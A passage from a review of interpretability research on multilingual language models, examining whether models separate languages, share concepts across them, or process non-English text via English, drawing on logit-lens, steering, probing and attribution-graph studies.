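Basirat (2025), in *Multilingual Learning Strategies in Multilingual Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with 1,000 parallel sentences in 21 languages. Two of the models, BLOOM 1.7B and mGPT 1.3B, are decoders, which predict each token from those before it. The others, mBERT and two sizes of XLM-R, are encoders, which use the text on both sides of a token. Basirat trained a small classifier to identify the language from single tokens' hidden states and calculated

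usable information = 1 − (uncertainty with the hidden state) / (uncertainty without it)

In the decoders, this score rose with depth. In the encoders, it fell after the second layer and recovered only near the top. The score was higher for languages in a decoder's training data than for other languages.

Basirat also estimated how much each entry of a hidden state contributed to predicting the next token, and tested whether the contribution differed between languages. The share of entries whose contribution differed grew with depth in mGPT, but declined gently in BLOOM for languages in the training data. Basirat concludes from both tests that decoders develop a distinct feature space for each language. This goes further than the evidence supports, because with about 20,000 tokens per language, even a small difference in contribution can be statistically significant, and an entry that contributes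 more in Finnish than in French may still encode the same thing in both.

The two studies seem to disagree about early layers, where Martins and Dunn found clear separation and Basirat found little information about language. The difference in their methods may account for this, since a single comma or word fragment may carry almost no information about its language until attention brings in context, whereas an average over a whole sentence combines many small clues even in early layers.

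### Two clouds with the same shape

The test of Martins and Dunn compares each sentence with three language centres and never with its own translation. Language has no competitor in it, so the result can't show that language outweighs content. A small example makes this clear. Represent four English sentences by points (x, y), where x stands for content and y for language:

- Photosynthesis: (0, 0)
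- Plant respiration: (1, 0)
- Interest rates: (10, 0)
- Inflation: (12, 0)

Adding the same vector (0, s) to each English point gives the point for its Chinese translation. The distances between points are the same in both languages, so photosynthesis and respiration are nearest neighbours in both, as are interest rates and inflation. The English centre is at (5.75, 0) and the Chinese centre is at (5.75, s).

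If s is 0.5, the English photosynthesis sentence is only 0.5 from its translation. It is 5.75 from the English centre and 5.77 from the Chinese centre, so the centre test still assigns it to English. The same happens for all eight points and for any s above zero. What changes with s is whether a translation is closer than other sentences in the same language:

| | s = 0.5 | s = 5 | s = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
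| Nearest neighbours agree between languages | All | All | All |
| Sentence is nearest its own language's centre | All | All | All |
| Translation is closer than a same-language sentence on the other topic | All | All | None |
| Translation is closer than a same-language sentence on the same topic | All | None | None |

The first two rows correspond to the findings of Acevedo and colleagues and of Martins and Dunn, and both hold at every size of shift. The third row compares the photosynthesis sentence E with its translation C and the economics sentence U, and the result depends on how large the shift is compared with the differences in content.

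The example works because the shift between languages is at right angles to the differences in content. In a real model, the shift only has to lie along directions in which sentences of one language vary little, and with thousands of directions available it can be quite small. Suppose sentences vary equally, with standard deviation σ, along all 2,048 directions of a hidden state in Llama 3.2 1B. If the centres of two languages were only 4.3σ apart, 98.4% of sentences would be closer to their own language's centre. Two random sentences would be about 64σ apart if they were in the same language and 64.1σ apart if they were in different ones. Real hidden states vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the shift would be larger relative to the distance between sentences, but it still wouldn't have to be large to separate the languages almost perfectly.

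Measurements suggest that much of the difference between languages is a shift of this kind. *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports on two models that process text and images. For 97% of English inputs in one model and 96% in the other, the closest hidden state in another language belonged to the input's translation. After the researchers subtracted each language's centre, both figures rose above 99.9%. In the second model, the average cosine similarity of mismatched pairs fell from 0.811 to 0.001, and the margin of matched pairs over mismatched ones grew from 0.094 to 0.688.

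*On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (2020) found that subtracting each language's mean representation in mBERT made languages harder to identify and translations much easier to find. *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (2022) describes languages as occupying separate regions of the representation space while encoding information such as part of speech along shared axes.

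Shifting hidden states can also make a probe work in a second language. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025) studied probes for whether a question lies within a model's knowledge, and shifted hidden states between English, Thai and Chinese by the difference between the languages' average hidden states. Averages from about 7,000 unrelated texts per language worked roughly as well as those from about 480 translated questions, so the shift depends on the languages and not on matching particular sentences.

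### What a constant shift leaves unexplained

Model size alone does not explain the apparent conflict. Acevedo and colleagues found their usual curve in a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters, the same size and family as the model in which Martins and Dunn found near-perfect separation. Martins and Dunn also accept that their results do not rule out concepts shared between languages.

However, a constant shift can't be the whole difference. It would leave every sentence's neighbours unchanged and give a mutual-neighbour score of 1, but the score for English and Italian in DeepSeek-V3 peaked at about 0.4. Some of the shortfall may come from loose translations and averaging different numbers of words. The rest comes from the model arranging the sentences of the two languages somewhat differently.

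Researchers also disagree about where language outweighs content. According to *LASA* (2026), sentences group mainly by language in the early layers, by meaning in the middle and by language again near the output. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) and Wu and colleagues, who studied English and Chinese, also found that the middle layers had the largest gap in similarity between translations and unrelated sentences. But *CLaS-Bench* (2026) describes the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B as independent of language. In that model, probes identified the language with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 of 32 onwards, and the average vectors for different languages were furthest apart in layers 22 to 32. The studies agree more about the late layers, where the model has to choose words in a particular language.

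Part of the disagreement comes from the measures. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) tested a neighbourhood score on 21 models before and after subtracting the average hidden state across all languages. The subtraction changed the peak score by at most 0.010 for single tokens, but by up to 0.127 for averaged sentences. Acevedo and colleagues note that a shift common to all points does not affect their measure, but this holds only approximately because they scale hidden states to the same length before measuring distances.

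The effect of model size is unsettled too. Larger Llama 3 models had more similar neighbourhoods across languages. Yet *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) reports that larger models, such as Gemma 27B, move hidden states into regions for individual languages, while smaller ones move them towards English. Both results could be true if larger models keep languages further apart but make their internal arrangements more similar, which neither study tested. Training also matters. In *Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval*, similarity to English levelled off about halfway through the layers in Llama 3.1 8B, but it was weaker and varied more between languages in the similarly sized Llama 2 7B.

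Results from one pair of languages may not carry over to another. *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that in the early and late layers of several models, languages cluster by linguistic features and by how much training text exists for them. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) examined the vectors that three models use to score output words. The difference between a word and its translation pointed in a fairly consistent direction for English and French, but less so for Dutch and Swedish, so a single vector may describe the difference between closely related languages less well.

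Hungarian matched English less closely than the other five languages did in DeepSeek-V3. It also had the least text online and was the only one outside the Indo-European family, and either difference could explain the weaker match. To examine the first explanation, Acevedo and colleagues compared 12 languages with English in Qwen3-8B. Languages with more online text had a lower minimum Information Imbalance, with a correlation of −0.86 without Chinese and −0.56 (p = 0.06) with it. They had reasons to exclude Chinese, since their source probably underestimates the amount of Chinese text online and Qwen's Chinese developers very likely trained the model on a great deal of it. But Chinese was also the only outlier, and without it only three non-Indo-European languages remained, too few to separate the effect of training data from that of language family.

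## Whether a model that reads Chinese passes through English

English gets special attention in studies of translation, partly because researchers usually compare other languages with it and partly because most models learn from more English than any other language. Translations have similar representations in the middle layers, but this similarity does not show what they share. A model might convert Chinese into something like English, work on that, and convert the result back, or it might represent meaning in a form that belongs to no language. The question arose because researchers using the logit lens often find English words in the middle layers of a model that is reading and writing Chinese. They accept this finding but disagree about how to interpret it.

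### English words inside Llama 2

In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues looked for English inside Llama 2. English made up 89.7% of that model's training text and Chinese only 0.13%, although this still came to 2.6 billion tokens. They used three tasks, each with one obvious next word:

- Translation: the prompt gives four French, German or Russian words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth word, such as "fleur", for the model to translate.
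- Repetition: the prompt gives four Chinese words, each with a copy of itself, then a fifth word for the model to copy.
- Filling in: after two examples, the model supplies the Chinese word missing from a description, such as one of something people give as a gift and find in gardens.

"Do Llamas Work in English?" uses 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama 2 and have single-token English translations, so at each layer the logit lens gives one probability for 花 and one for its translation, "flower". The paper also covers the tasks in German, French and Russian, leaving out words that start with the same token as their English equivalents.

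In the translation and fill-in tasks, neither the English word nor the Chinese word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply and then declined, while the Chinese word's grew slowly, overtook it and jumped in the last five layers. All three sizes of the model showed this pattern, even though neither the question nor the answer was in English. In the repetition task, the Chinese word's probability rose alongside the English word's. Wendler and colleagues suspect that tokenization explains this difference, because every Chinese word in the test was a single token. Only 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian were single tokens, and in those languages the English word still came first.

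They then measured how much of a hidden state the lens can detect. The output matrix has one row, or output vector, for each token in the vocabulary. Their measure, token energy, is

E² = (average of cos² between the state and each output vector) / (average of cos² between pairs of output vectors)

A low value means that most of the state points in directions that hardly affect the lens. In the 80-layer version of Llama 2, translation into Chinese went through three phases:

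| Layers | Lens prediction | Token energy E | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | Spread almost evenly over the vocabulary | About 20% | None |
| 41–70 | Concentrated on a few tokens | About 20% | English |
| 71–80 | Concentrated on a few tokens | Rises to 30% | Chinese |

In layers 41 to 70, the lens assigns high probability to English words based on a small part of the hidden state. Wendler and colleagues therefore propose that these layers represent concepts, rather than concluding that Llama 2 translates into English. They suggest that English output vectors lie closer to the concepts than Chinese ones do because the model saw so much English in training. In their account, the last layers then turn the concept into a word of the required language.

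### The semantic hub hypothesis

Wu and colleagues extended this idea to ordinary text and to other kinds of data, such as sums and images. Their semantic hub hypothesis is named after a neuroscience theory that one brain region integrates information from regions specialised for functions such as sight and hearing. The hypothesis is that inputs with the same meaning have more similar hidden states in a language model's middle layers than unrelated inputs do, and that these states are also close to the output vectors of words in the model's main training language. For example, when a model trained mainly on English is given a Chinese text meaning "This paper is so hard to", its hidden state in those layers should be closer to the output vector of "write" than to that of the Chinese equivalent.

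Their 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences supported the first claim in all four models they tested, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama 2 and Llama 3 learned mainly from English, Baichuan-2 learned mainly from Chinese, and BLOOM learned from a more balanced mix.

For the second claim, they gave Llama 3 the beginnings of 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia. At each layer, they compared the lens probability of the next Chinese token with that of the first token of its English translation. Neither was above chance in the early layers. From about layer 17 to layer 31 of 32, the English token was substantially more probable than the Chinese one.

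They also used 10,000 Wikipedia sentences to estimate which language the lens favoured across its whole vocabulary. In the Llama models, the lens favoured English in the middle layers even when the text was Chinese. When Baichuan-2 read English, its middle layers were closer to Chinese and only its final layers were closer to English. In BLOOM, the lens did not clearly favour any language.

BLOOM therefore supports the first claim but not the second, which suggests that translations can share a representation without a dominant language to anchor it. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) also supports this. It found the usual shared representations in the middle layers of a small model that had learned no English.

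### Models with more than one main language

Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, compared Llama 2 with two models built for Japanese, all with 13 billion parameters and 40 layers. Swallow is Llama 2 with further training on 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese. LLM-jp started from scratch on equal amounts of English and Japanese. Zhong and colleagues used 166 words with versions in four languages, and multiplied the lens probabilities of successive tokens for words that need more than one. In the fill-in task, these languages led in the middle layers:

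| Model | Japanese task | French task | Chinese task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | English | English | English |
| Swallow | English and Japanese | English, with some Japanese | English, with some Japanese |
| LLM-jp | Japanese | English more than Japanese | Japanese more than English |

LLM-jp's intermediate language changes with the language of the task. It tends to be English for French and Japanese for Chinese, in each case the more closely related of the two, or at least the one with more similar writing.

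The training mix also mattered in more recent tests. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the logit lens to Qwen3 and two models with extra Japanese training, one of them from the Swallow family. On difficult science questions in English, Qwen3 shifted to English tokens at an earlier layer than the other two. Because Japanese and Chinese share many characters, the test could only distinguish English tokens from all others.

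*LinguaMap* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3 with BLOOM on exam questions in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. In Qwen3, the lens showed mostly English through the middle layers and the language of the question only near the end. BLOOM again showed no bias towards English. Qwen3's training text covered 119 languages and dialects, so training on many languages doesn't by itself remove the English words.

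But BLOOM may be a poor test of what language a model reasons in. The version that Tamo and colleagues used answered only 15.8% of the exam questions correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and solved under 1% of a set of maths problems. English may be absent from its middle layers partly because little reasoning takes place there.

### Two hidden states that look the same through the lens

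A small example shows why the lens curves alone can't settle the dispute. Suppose a hidden state has three entries, one each for the concept of a flower, English and Chinese. To score a word, the lens multiplies each entry by the matching entry of the word's output vector and adds the results.

| | Output vector of "flower" | Output vector of 花 | Middle-layer state | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
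| English in the state | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | (16, 4, 0) | 20 and 16 |
| No English in the state | (1, 1, 0) | (0.8, 0, 1) | (20, 0, 0) | 20 and 16 |

Suppose the lens gives "flower" a score of 20 and 花 a score of 16 in two models. One model has marked the concept as English, while the other has not but has an output vector for 花 that matches the concept slightly less well than its vector for "flower" does. Softmax turns differences in score into ratios of probability, so in both models "flower" is e⁴ ≈ 55 times as probable as 花. If a late layer adds 10 to the Chinese entry, the scores become 20 and 26 in both models, and 花 is about 400 times as probable as "flower". We would therefore see English rise and then Chinese replace it whether or not the model had ever represented the flower in English.

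### The case for reasoning in English

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make the strongest claim in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, where they propose that a model converts a question into English in its early layers, reasons in English using attention, draws on knowledge from several languages using its MLPs, and converts the answer back to the original language at the end.

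To test this, they looked for neurons that matter for one language by setting each neuron to zero and measuring how much its layer's output changed. They kept the neurons that mattered for every document in that language. Switching off these neurons, about 0.13% of the total, reduced a model's average score for summarising text in four languages from 26.6 to 0.37. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons had no effect. In Mistral 7B, attention had fewer language-specific neurons in the middle layers than elsewhere, while the MLPs had about as many at every depth.

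They then gave Mistral maths problems. Switching off language-specific neurons everywhere except in the attention of the middle layers did not reduce accuracy in English, but reduced it by 8.0 points in other languages. Switching them off in the middle layers reduced accuracy by about 8 points in both English and the other languages. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning in every language relies on English.

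The experiment shows that all the languages depend on the middle layers, but damage to a shared, neutral computation would have the same effect. The drop in English is also weak evidence, because switching off random neurons in those layers reduced English accuracy by 6.8 points.

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) studied free writing instead of single words. As Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" in English before the model wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil". Small grammatical words such as "du" and "le" did not appear in English first. Schut and colleagues had four models write 720 sentences each and checked whether each word's English equivalent appeared through the lens. In Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1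 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B, which was designed for 23 languages.

Their other main result comes from steering vectors and doesn't depend on the lens. A steering vector pushes a model towards a topic when added to its hidden states, and they calculated these vectors from sentences in each language. A trial succeeded if the model wrote a coherent sentence with the target word. Vectors from English sentences worked best. When the prompt and output were in another language, they still outperformed vectors from that language. Schut and colleagues argue that in a neutral space, vectors from every language should work about equally well.

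That inference assumes the vectors are equally good estimates. If a model learned the concept "animal" mostly from English, its hidden states for English sentences may represent animals more clearly, which would make a vector calculated from French sentences noisier. English vectors could then work better even in a language-neutral space.

Zhong and colleagues report a different kind of evidence for reasoning in English. They asked questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the month in which the Japanese school year starts. The middle layers produced answers that suited the culture of the intermediate language, and later layers corrected them. A lens that was only biased toward English words would not obviously change the answer's meaning as well. However, the set of questions was small, and a model might first retrieve the most common answer in its training text without translating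 the question into English.

The hypothesis that models reason in English explains well both the results for nouns and verbs in Llama and the effect of English steering vectors. It can explain the results for Baichuan-2 and LLM-jp only if "English" is replaced with "the main training language". Zhao and colleagues accept this change, since they found that Chinese dominated reasoning in a version of Llama adapted to Chinese. Even then, LLM-jp would have to reason in two languages and have a way of choosing between them, and BLOOM would have no language of reasoning detectable with the lens.

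### The case for concepts that lean towards English

The account by Wendler and colleagues explains more of these results. Translations can be similar in BLOOM because a shared space doesn't need a main language, and the lens favours Chinese in Baichuan-2 because Chinese shaped its concepts. The account also fits the split between kinds of words, since "soleil" and "sun" name the same concept, while "du" is chosen according to French grammar and has no single English equivalent.

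Another experiment by Schut and colleagues fits this account better than their own. They mixed the hidden states for "The capital of Canada is" and its Dutch translation in different proportions. Accuracy mostly stayed between its levels for the two languages, and the main change was in the language of the answer. We would expect this if a state is roughly the sum of a part for Ottawa and a part for the language. If the model had already translated the Dutch question into English, the two states would differ little.

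LLM-jp is harder to explain, because if its concepts leaned towards one language, they should do so whether the task was in French or Chinese. Possibly, the middle layers already contain information about the output language, which also raises the scores of words in related languages. Consistent with this, Martins and Dunn found that sentences in Llama 3.2 1B stayed close to their own language's average at every layer. If so, the space is less neutral than its name suggests. The account also doesn't predict how strong the lean should be, so it is compatible with almost any amount of English.

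### How much of the English comes from the lens

A more sceptical view is that the lens shows English words because they are the easiest to decode, not because the middle layers have any special relation to English. In a model trained mostly on English, common English words usually have their own tokens, and their output vectors have had the most training in matching concepts. The lens is less likely to show a concept's Chinese name if that name needs two tokens. The same bias would favour Chinese in Baichuan-2.

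This view differs from that of Wendler and colleagues in what it predicts for other tools. If the hidden states themselves lie nearer English, a measurement that doesn't use the output vocabulary should find English too. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared three tools on the same hidden states, using up to 12 models and 27 languages:

- The ordinary logit lens.
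- The tuned lens, which first applies a correction for each layer, trained to predict the model's final hidden state.
- A mixture model, which fits one cloud of points to the hidden states of each language and finds the cloud to which a new state most probably belongs.

On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the ordinary lens gave English much more probability than the other tools did. The gap was clearest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1, between half and three quarters of the way through the layers. There the ordinary lens still strongly favoured English, while the mixture model already favoured the language of the question. In Apertus, the most multilingual of the main models tested, both tools gave English little probability in the late layers.

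This is good evidence that the lens overstates English, but neither of the other tools is neutral. The tuned lens is trained to predict the final state, which pushes its readings towards the output language, so Wendler and colleagues avoided it. The mixture model has the opposite weakness from the lens, because it can detect that a state came from Turkish text without showing what form its content takes. In the example of two clouds with the same shape, it would assign every sentence to its own language's cloud even if the contents matched perfectly. Bayazit and colleagues accept that their comparison can't show which tool is right.

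Mixture models may also be an unreliable measure of sharing. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* tested a mixture-model score that counts how often a token fits another language's cloud better than its own language's. The score was 0.03 for both XGLM 4.5B, a multilingual model, and OPT 6.7B, which was trained almost entirely on English. A score based on nearest neighbours separated them clearly, at 0.44 for XGLM and 0.15 for OPT.

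In the mixture model analysis, many of Aya 23 8B's states moved temporarily into the English cloud. In Llama 2, some states moved to English and some to other languages. Because the mixture model doesn't use the output vocabulary, these moves to English can't be an artifact of the lens.

*Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen et al., 2026) shows that the apparent language of a state can depend on the text used to fit the lens. Like the tuned lens, the lenses it tested use a sample of text to learn how to transform a state before applying the output step. For a Chinese question about the capital of the UK, a lens fitted on English text produced "London" from layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, while a lens fitted on Chinese text produced 伦敦 from the same state. In Ministral 3 8B, English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens on 64% to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer. Lenses fitted on different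 texts in the same language gave different top tokens on only 1% to 10%.

To see what such readings have in common, He and colleagues broke the output vectors down into sparse features. In the London example, the same feature contributed most to the scores of both words. Across all 80 prompts at that layer, the two lenses gave different top tokens 51% of the time but shared a leading feature 75% of the time. This suggests that the state often contains something both words express, and the lens determines which word ranks first.

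These results concern fitted lenses. The ordinary logit lens is not fitted to a sample of text that could be replaced, but it uses the model's output matrix, which was learned from the training text, so a similar bias is likely. That bias would be harder to check because each model has only one output matrix.

The bias can't explain effects that appear without a lens. The English topic vectors of Schut and colleagues are one such effect. Another comes from *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which found that pushing Qwen3.5-2B from Chinese to English worked over more layers and strengths than pushing it from English to Chinese. At layer 18, one push toward English reduced the share of Chinese characters in the output from 89% to 0.3%. In *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), activation patching and the logit lens both placed the start of an English default in the middle layers. A preference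 for English as the output language could cause both papers' results without any reasoning in English. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) gives more direct evidence about reasoning. It found that internal processing converges on an English-centred path, especially in languages with plenty of training text and on problems that the model solves correctly. But correct solutions may resemble one another in any two languages, so a fair test would also have to compare, say, French with German.

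## The same question in several languages, followed through internal features

The logit lens shows which word a hidden state is closest to, but not which parts of that state the model later uses. Sparse features allow a closer comparison. If the same feature is active on an English question and its Chinese translation, and changing it affects both answers in the same way, the two questions share that part of the computation, whatever word the lens produces.

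Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, followed one question through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Each version ended with an opening quotation mark, so the next word should be "large" or "big" in English, "grand" in French and 大 in Chinese.

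### How an attribution graph works

To trace how features influence one another, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the MLP outputs of their own layer and all later layers. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.

For each prompt, they kept the attention patterns from the original run, which specify how much each position draws on the ones before it. They also added error terms to make up the difference between the transcoder's output and that of the real MLPs. With the attention patterns fixed, the input to a feature is a simple sum, and each earlier feature contributes

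activation of the earlier feature × weight connecting the two

For example, a feature with an activation of 3 and a connecting weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows leading from the prompt to the predicted word. The researchers removed the features and arrows that had little influence on the answer, then grouped features with related meanings by hand.

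The graph describes a copy of the model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers changed groups of features in the original model and checked whether the answer changed as the graph predicted. They chose and labeled the groups before running these tests.

### Three parts of one question

The graphs for the three languages had much the same structure. Lindsey and colleagues divide the computation into an operand ("small"), an operation ("opposite") and an output language, and each part has its own place in the network:

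- Operand: on the token for "small", "petit" or 小, early features respond to the idea of size.
- Operation: at the last token, features for antonyms become active in the middle layers.
- Output language: also at the last token, features in the first few layers indicate the language of the text. Some respond to an opening quotation mark in French, for example.

The operand and the operation together activate features that promote words for "large" in several languages. The language features then help select the right word.

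Of the 27 features in the groups that the researchers labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 of the 27 appeared in all three graphs after minor features were removed, so a feature could be active in every language but matter much less to the answer in some of them.

Even for this short question, the three versions come to share representations at more than one point. They share a representation of "small" early on, at the position of the adjective, and one of "opposite" later, at the end of the prompt. The French word "contraire" also takes up several tokens, which the model has to combine before it can activate the shared features.

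### Replacing one part at a time

Lindsey and colleagues then replaced each part separately, by suppressing one group of features and activating another:

| Part | Features suppressed | Features activated | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Antonym | Synonym | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Operand | Size | Heat | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
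| Output language | Language of the prompt | Another language | The opposite of "small" in the other language |

The synonym and heat features came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. This is good evidence that the operand and the operation are causally interchangeable across languages, at least for this question. Inserting features from a Chinese prompt into an English one would test whether the substitution works equally well in the other direction.

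The synonym features had to be six times as active as they were in their own prompt. They began to change the answer at about four times their normal strength in every language, which suggests a common mechanism. However, such strong activations may never occur in ordinary use.

The graph also leaves out the most important step. The antonym features seem to turn "small" into "large" by changing which positions the model attends to, and the method can't trace this because it keeps the attention patterns fixed. The method also misses part of what the MLPs do. The transcoder's reconstruction error for Haiku was about 22% on a normalised scale, and the error terms could include a computation specific to one language.

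Cross-layer features also make it harder to find the depth at which a step happens. Suppose one layer computes a feature and a later layer uses it to compute another. A cross-layer transcoder can use one early feature to write both results, because its training penalises active features but adds little penalty for writing to extra layers. The graph would then place the second step earlier than the model performs it.

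We also don't know how typical the example is. Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. The opposite of a common adjective is a very simple thing to ask for, so the clear division into three parts may not hold for harder questions.

### Counting shared features in whole paragraphs

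To estimate how common shared features are, Lindsey and colleagues used paragraphs on many topics, with French and Chinese translations written by Claude. For every layer, they listed the features active anywhere in a paragraph and those active anywhere in its translation, then divided the number active in both by the number active in either. If each version activates 300 features and 100 of them are the same, the overlap is 100/500 = 0.2, even though each version shares a third of its features with the other. As a baseline, they calculated the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

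Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle were more often shared. Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, and the increase was especially clear for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the pairs without a common alphabet. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that the proportion of shared features was more than twice as high in Haiku as in the smaller model. The two models had separate transcoders, though, so some of the difference could come from how well each transcoder captured French and Chinese.

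Unrelated paragraphs in different languages are an easy baseline to beat, so the comparison can't show whether an English paragraph shares more features with its Chinese translation than with another English paragraph.

The measured overlap also depends on the size of the transcoder, since a larger one may split a feature for "large" into separate features for English and Chinese text. Such splitting is common. Across twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no feature was active on all twelve, and features were less general in larger transcoders. Because of this splitting, Lindsey and colleagues treat the generalisation they find as a lower bound. But a small transcoder can also merge two language-specific features into one, which would overstate the overlap.

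### Models trained on different mixtures of languages

Haiku's training data is not public, so we can't tell from the example how English contributed to the shared features. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* describes models trained on language mixtures that the researchers chose. They trained four models, each with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, on web text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the text, and the other four languages split the rest equally. At 90% English, each of the others made up 2.5%, or roughly 90 million tokens. They trained a fifth model on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English.

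Instead of comparing translations, the researchers measured how evenly each feature's activity was spread over the languages. They took the 100 short sequences that activated a feature most strongly, found the share p from each language, and calculated the entropy

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₅ ln p₅)

A feature that responds only to French scores 0. One that responds equally to French and English scores 0.69, and one that responds equally to all five languages scores 1.61. A layer's score is the average of its features' scores, weighted by how often each feature is active.

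In all the 12-layer models, the score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the output. The researchers found a similar rise and fall in Llama 3.2 1B. The model without English had the same profile, peaking at layers 5 and 6, so shared features in the middle layers do not require English. In models with only four layers, the score varied little from layer to layer. The researchers suggest that the pattern needs a minimum model size, but these models were also trained on simple children's stories rather than web text, which could have contributed.

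A feature with a high score may not represent a shared meaning, since one that responds to commas or dates would also be active in every language. The attribution graphs are better evidence. For prompts about the four seasons, the days of the week and opposites, groups of multilingual features again appeared in the middle layers. Graphs for predicting determiners, such as "the", contained mostly language-specific features. This agrees with Schut and colleagues' finding that small grammatical words did not appear in English first.

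Some words came to share features with their translations much earlier, sometimes in the first layer if both were single tokens. The tokenizer often split Arabic words into small fragments, even though the researchers had trained it on equal amounts of each language, and the model used its layers up to layer 3 to reassemble them. Splitting can therefore delay the point at which a word and its translation share features, and a profile averaged over many words hides this difference.

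### Features that select the output language

Near the output, the 12-layer models had a few features that were active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in one language. Earlier features and the tokens' starting vectors determined much of these late features' activity through direct, linear connections. When the researchers switched off one language's late features and added another's, using activations from a translated prompt, the correct word in the new language ranked much higher among the model's predictions. To make it the top prediction, they usually had to change other features too or try several intervention strengths.

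Changing features in Haiku's first few layers was enough to change the output language. The two results are compatible if early features detect the language, the residual stream carries this information through the middle layers, and late features use it to choose a word. This would also help explain why Martins and Dunn could identify a sentence's language at every layer. The small models sometimes had early features for the output language after an opening quotation mark, as Haiku did, but not consistently in other text. Haiku's early language features may therefore be partly specific to the form of the question.

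Models that had learned mostly English needed fewer of these features for English than for other languages. Lindsey and colleagues found a related asymmetry in Haiku, whose shared features for "large" had stronger direct connections to the English words than to the French or Chinese ones, which depended more on language-specific features. The features for English quotation marks promoted the English word mainly by suppressing other features that would have suppressed it. English is thus the default output of a largely shared computation. This supports the view that models use concepts that lean towards English, rather than translating fully into English.

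The abstract of the mixture study's first version, from November 2025, called the results "strong evidence for pivot language representations". The abstract of the February 2026 revision drops the term, although the body still uses it. The researchers used "pivot language" for the shared representation itself and argued from the start that it could emerge without English dominance, so the change matters less than it may seem. But in translation a pivot is usually an actual language, so the old wording suggested that the shared representation was itself a language such as English, which the results do not support.

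One set of figures in the study is also doubtful. The study reports that 77% to 84% of the features specific to other languages are also specific to English, with more overlap in models that learned more English. But it defines a feature as specific to a language only if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature can be specific to two languages only if exactly half of its sequences are in each, so this definition can't produce such high overlaps. The figures are poor evidence for the study's claim that other languages converge on English.

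In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model further on Arabic, Chinese or German and compared its features before and after. The features changed most in the late layers, which suggests that the model already had usable shared features but connected them poorly to words in its weaker languages.

### Grammar shared across languages

Languages mark grammar in different ways. English usually makes a noun plural by adding "-s", while Turkish adds "-ler" or "-lar". Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for features that represent number, gender, tense and similar concepts in 23 languages. They used sparse autoencoders at layer 16 of Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B, so their results don't show how sharing changes with depth.

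For each concept and language, they trained a probe on the hidden states and estimated which features most influenced its output. They compared the 32 most influential features across languages. The overlap, calculated as in the Haiku experiment, was as high as 50% for some concepts, which means that two languages shared about 21 of their 32 features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Overlap was similar in the two models, although Llama's training data was mainly English and Aya is designed for 23 languages.

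Brinkmann and colleagues next removed every feature that was influential in at least two languages. In Llama, the probes' average performance fell to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced performance almost as much, to 64%, so the probes relied mostly on features common to many languages rather than on those shared only by a similar pair, such as Spanish and Portuguese.

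The autoencoders may make grammar look more shared than it is, because they were trained on mostly English text and were unlikely to learn a separate feature used only for Turkish plurals. The researchers checked that the autoencoders reconstructed other languages well, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. They also changed the features while the models were translating, because a feature that affects a probe's performance may not be one the model itself uses. They report that they could alter the grammar of the output with few side effects.

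### Whether a recurring feature has the same effect

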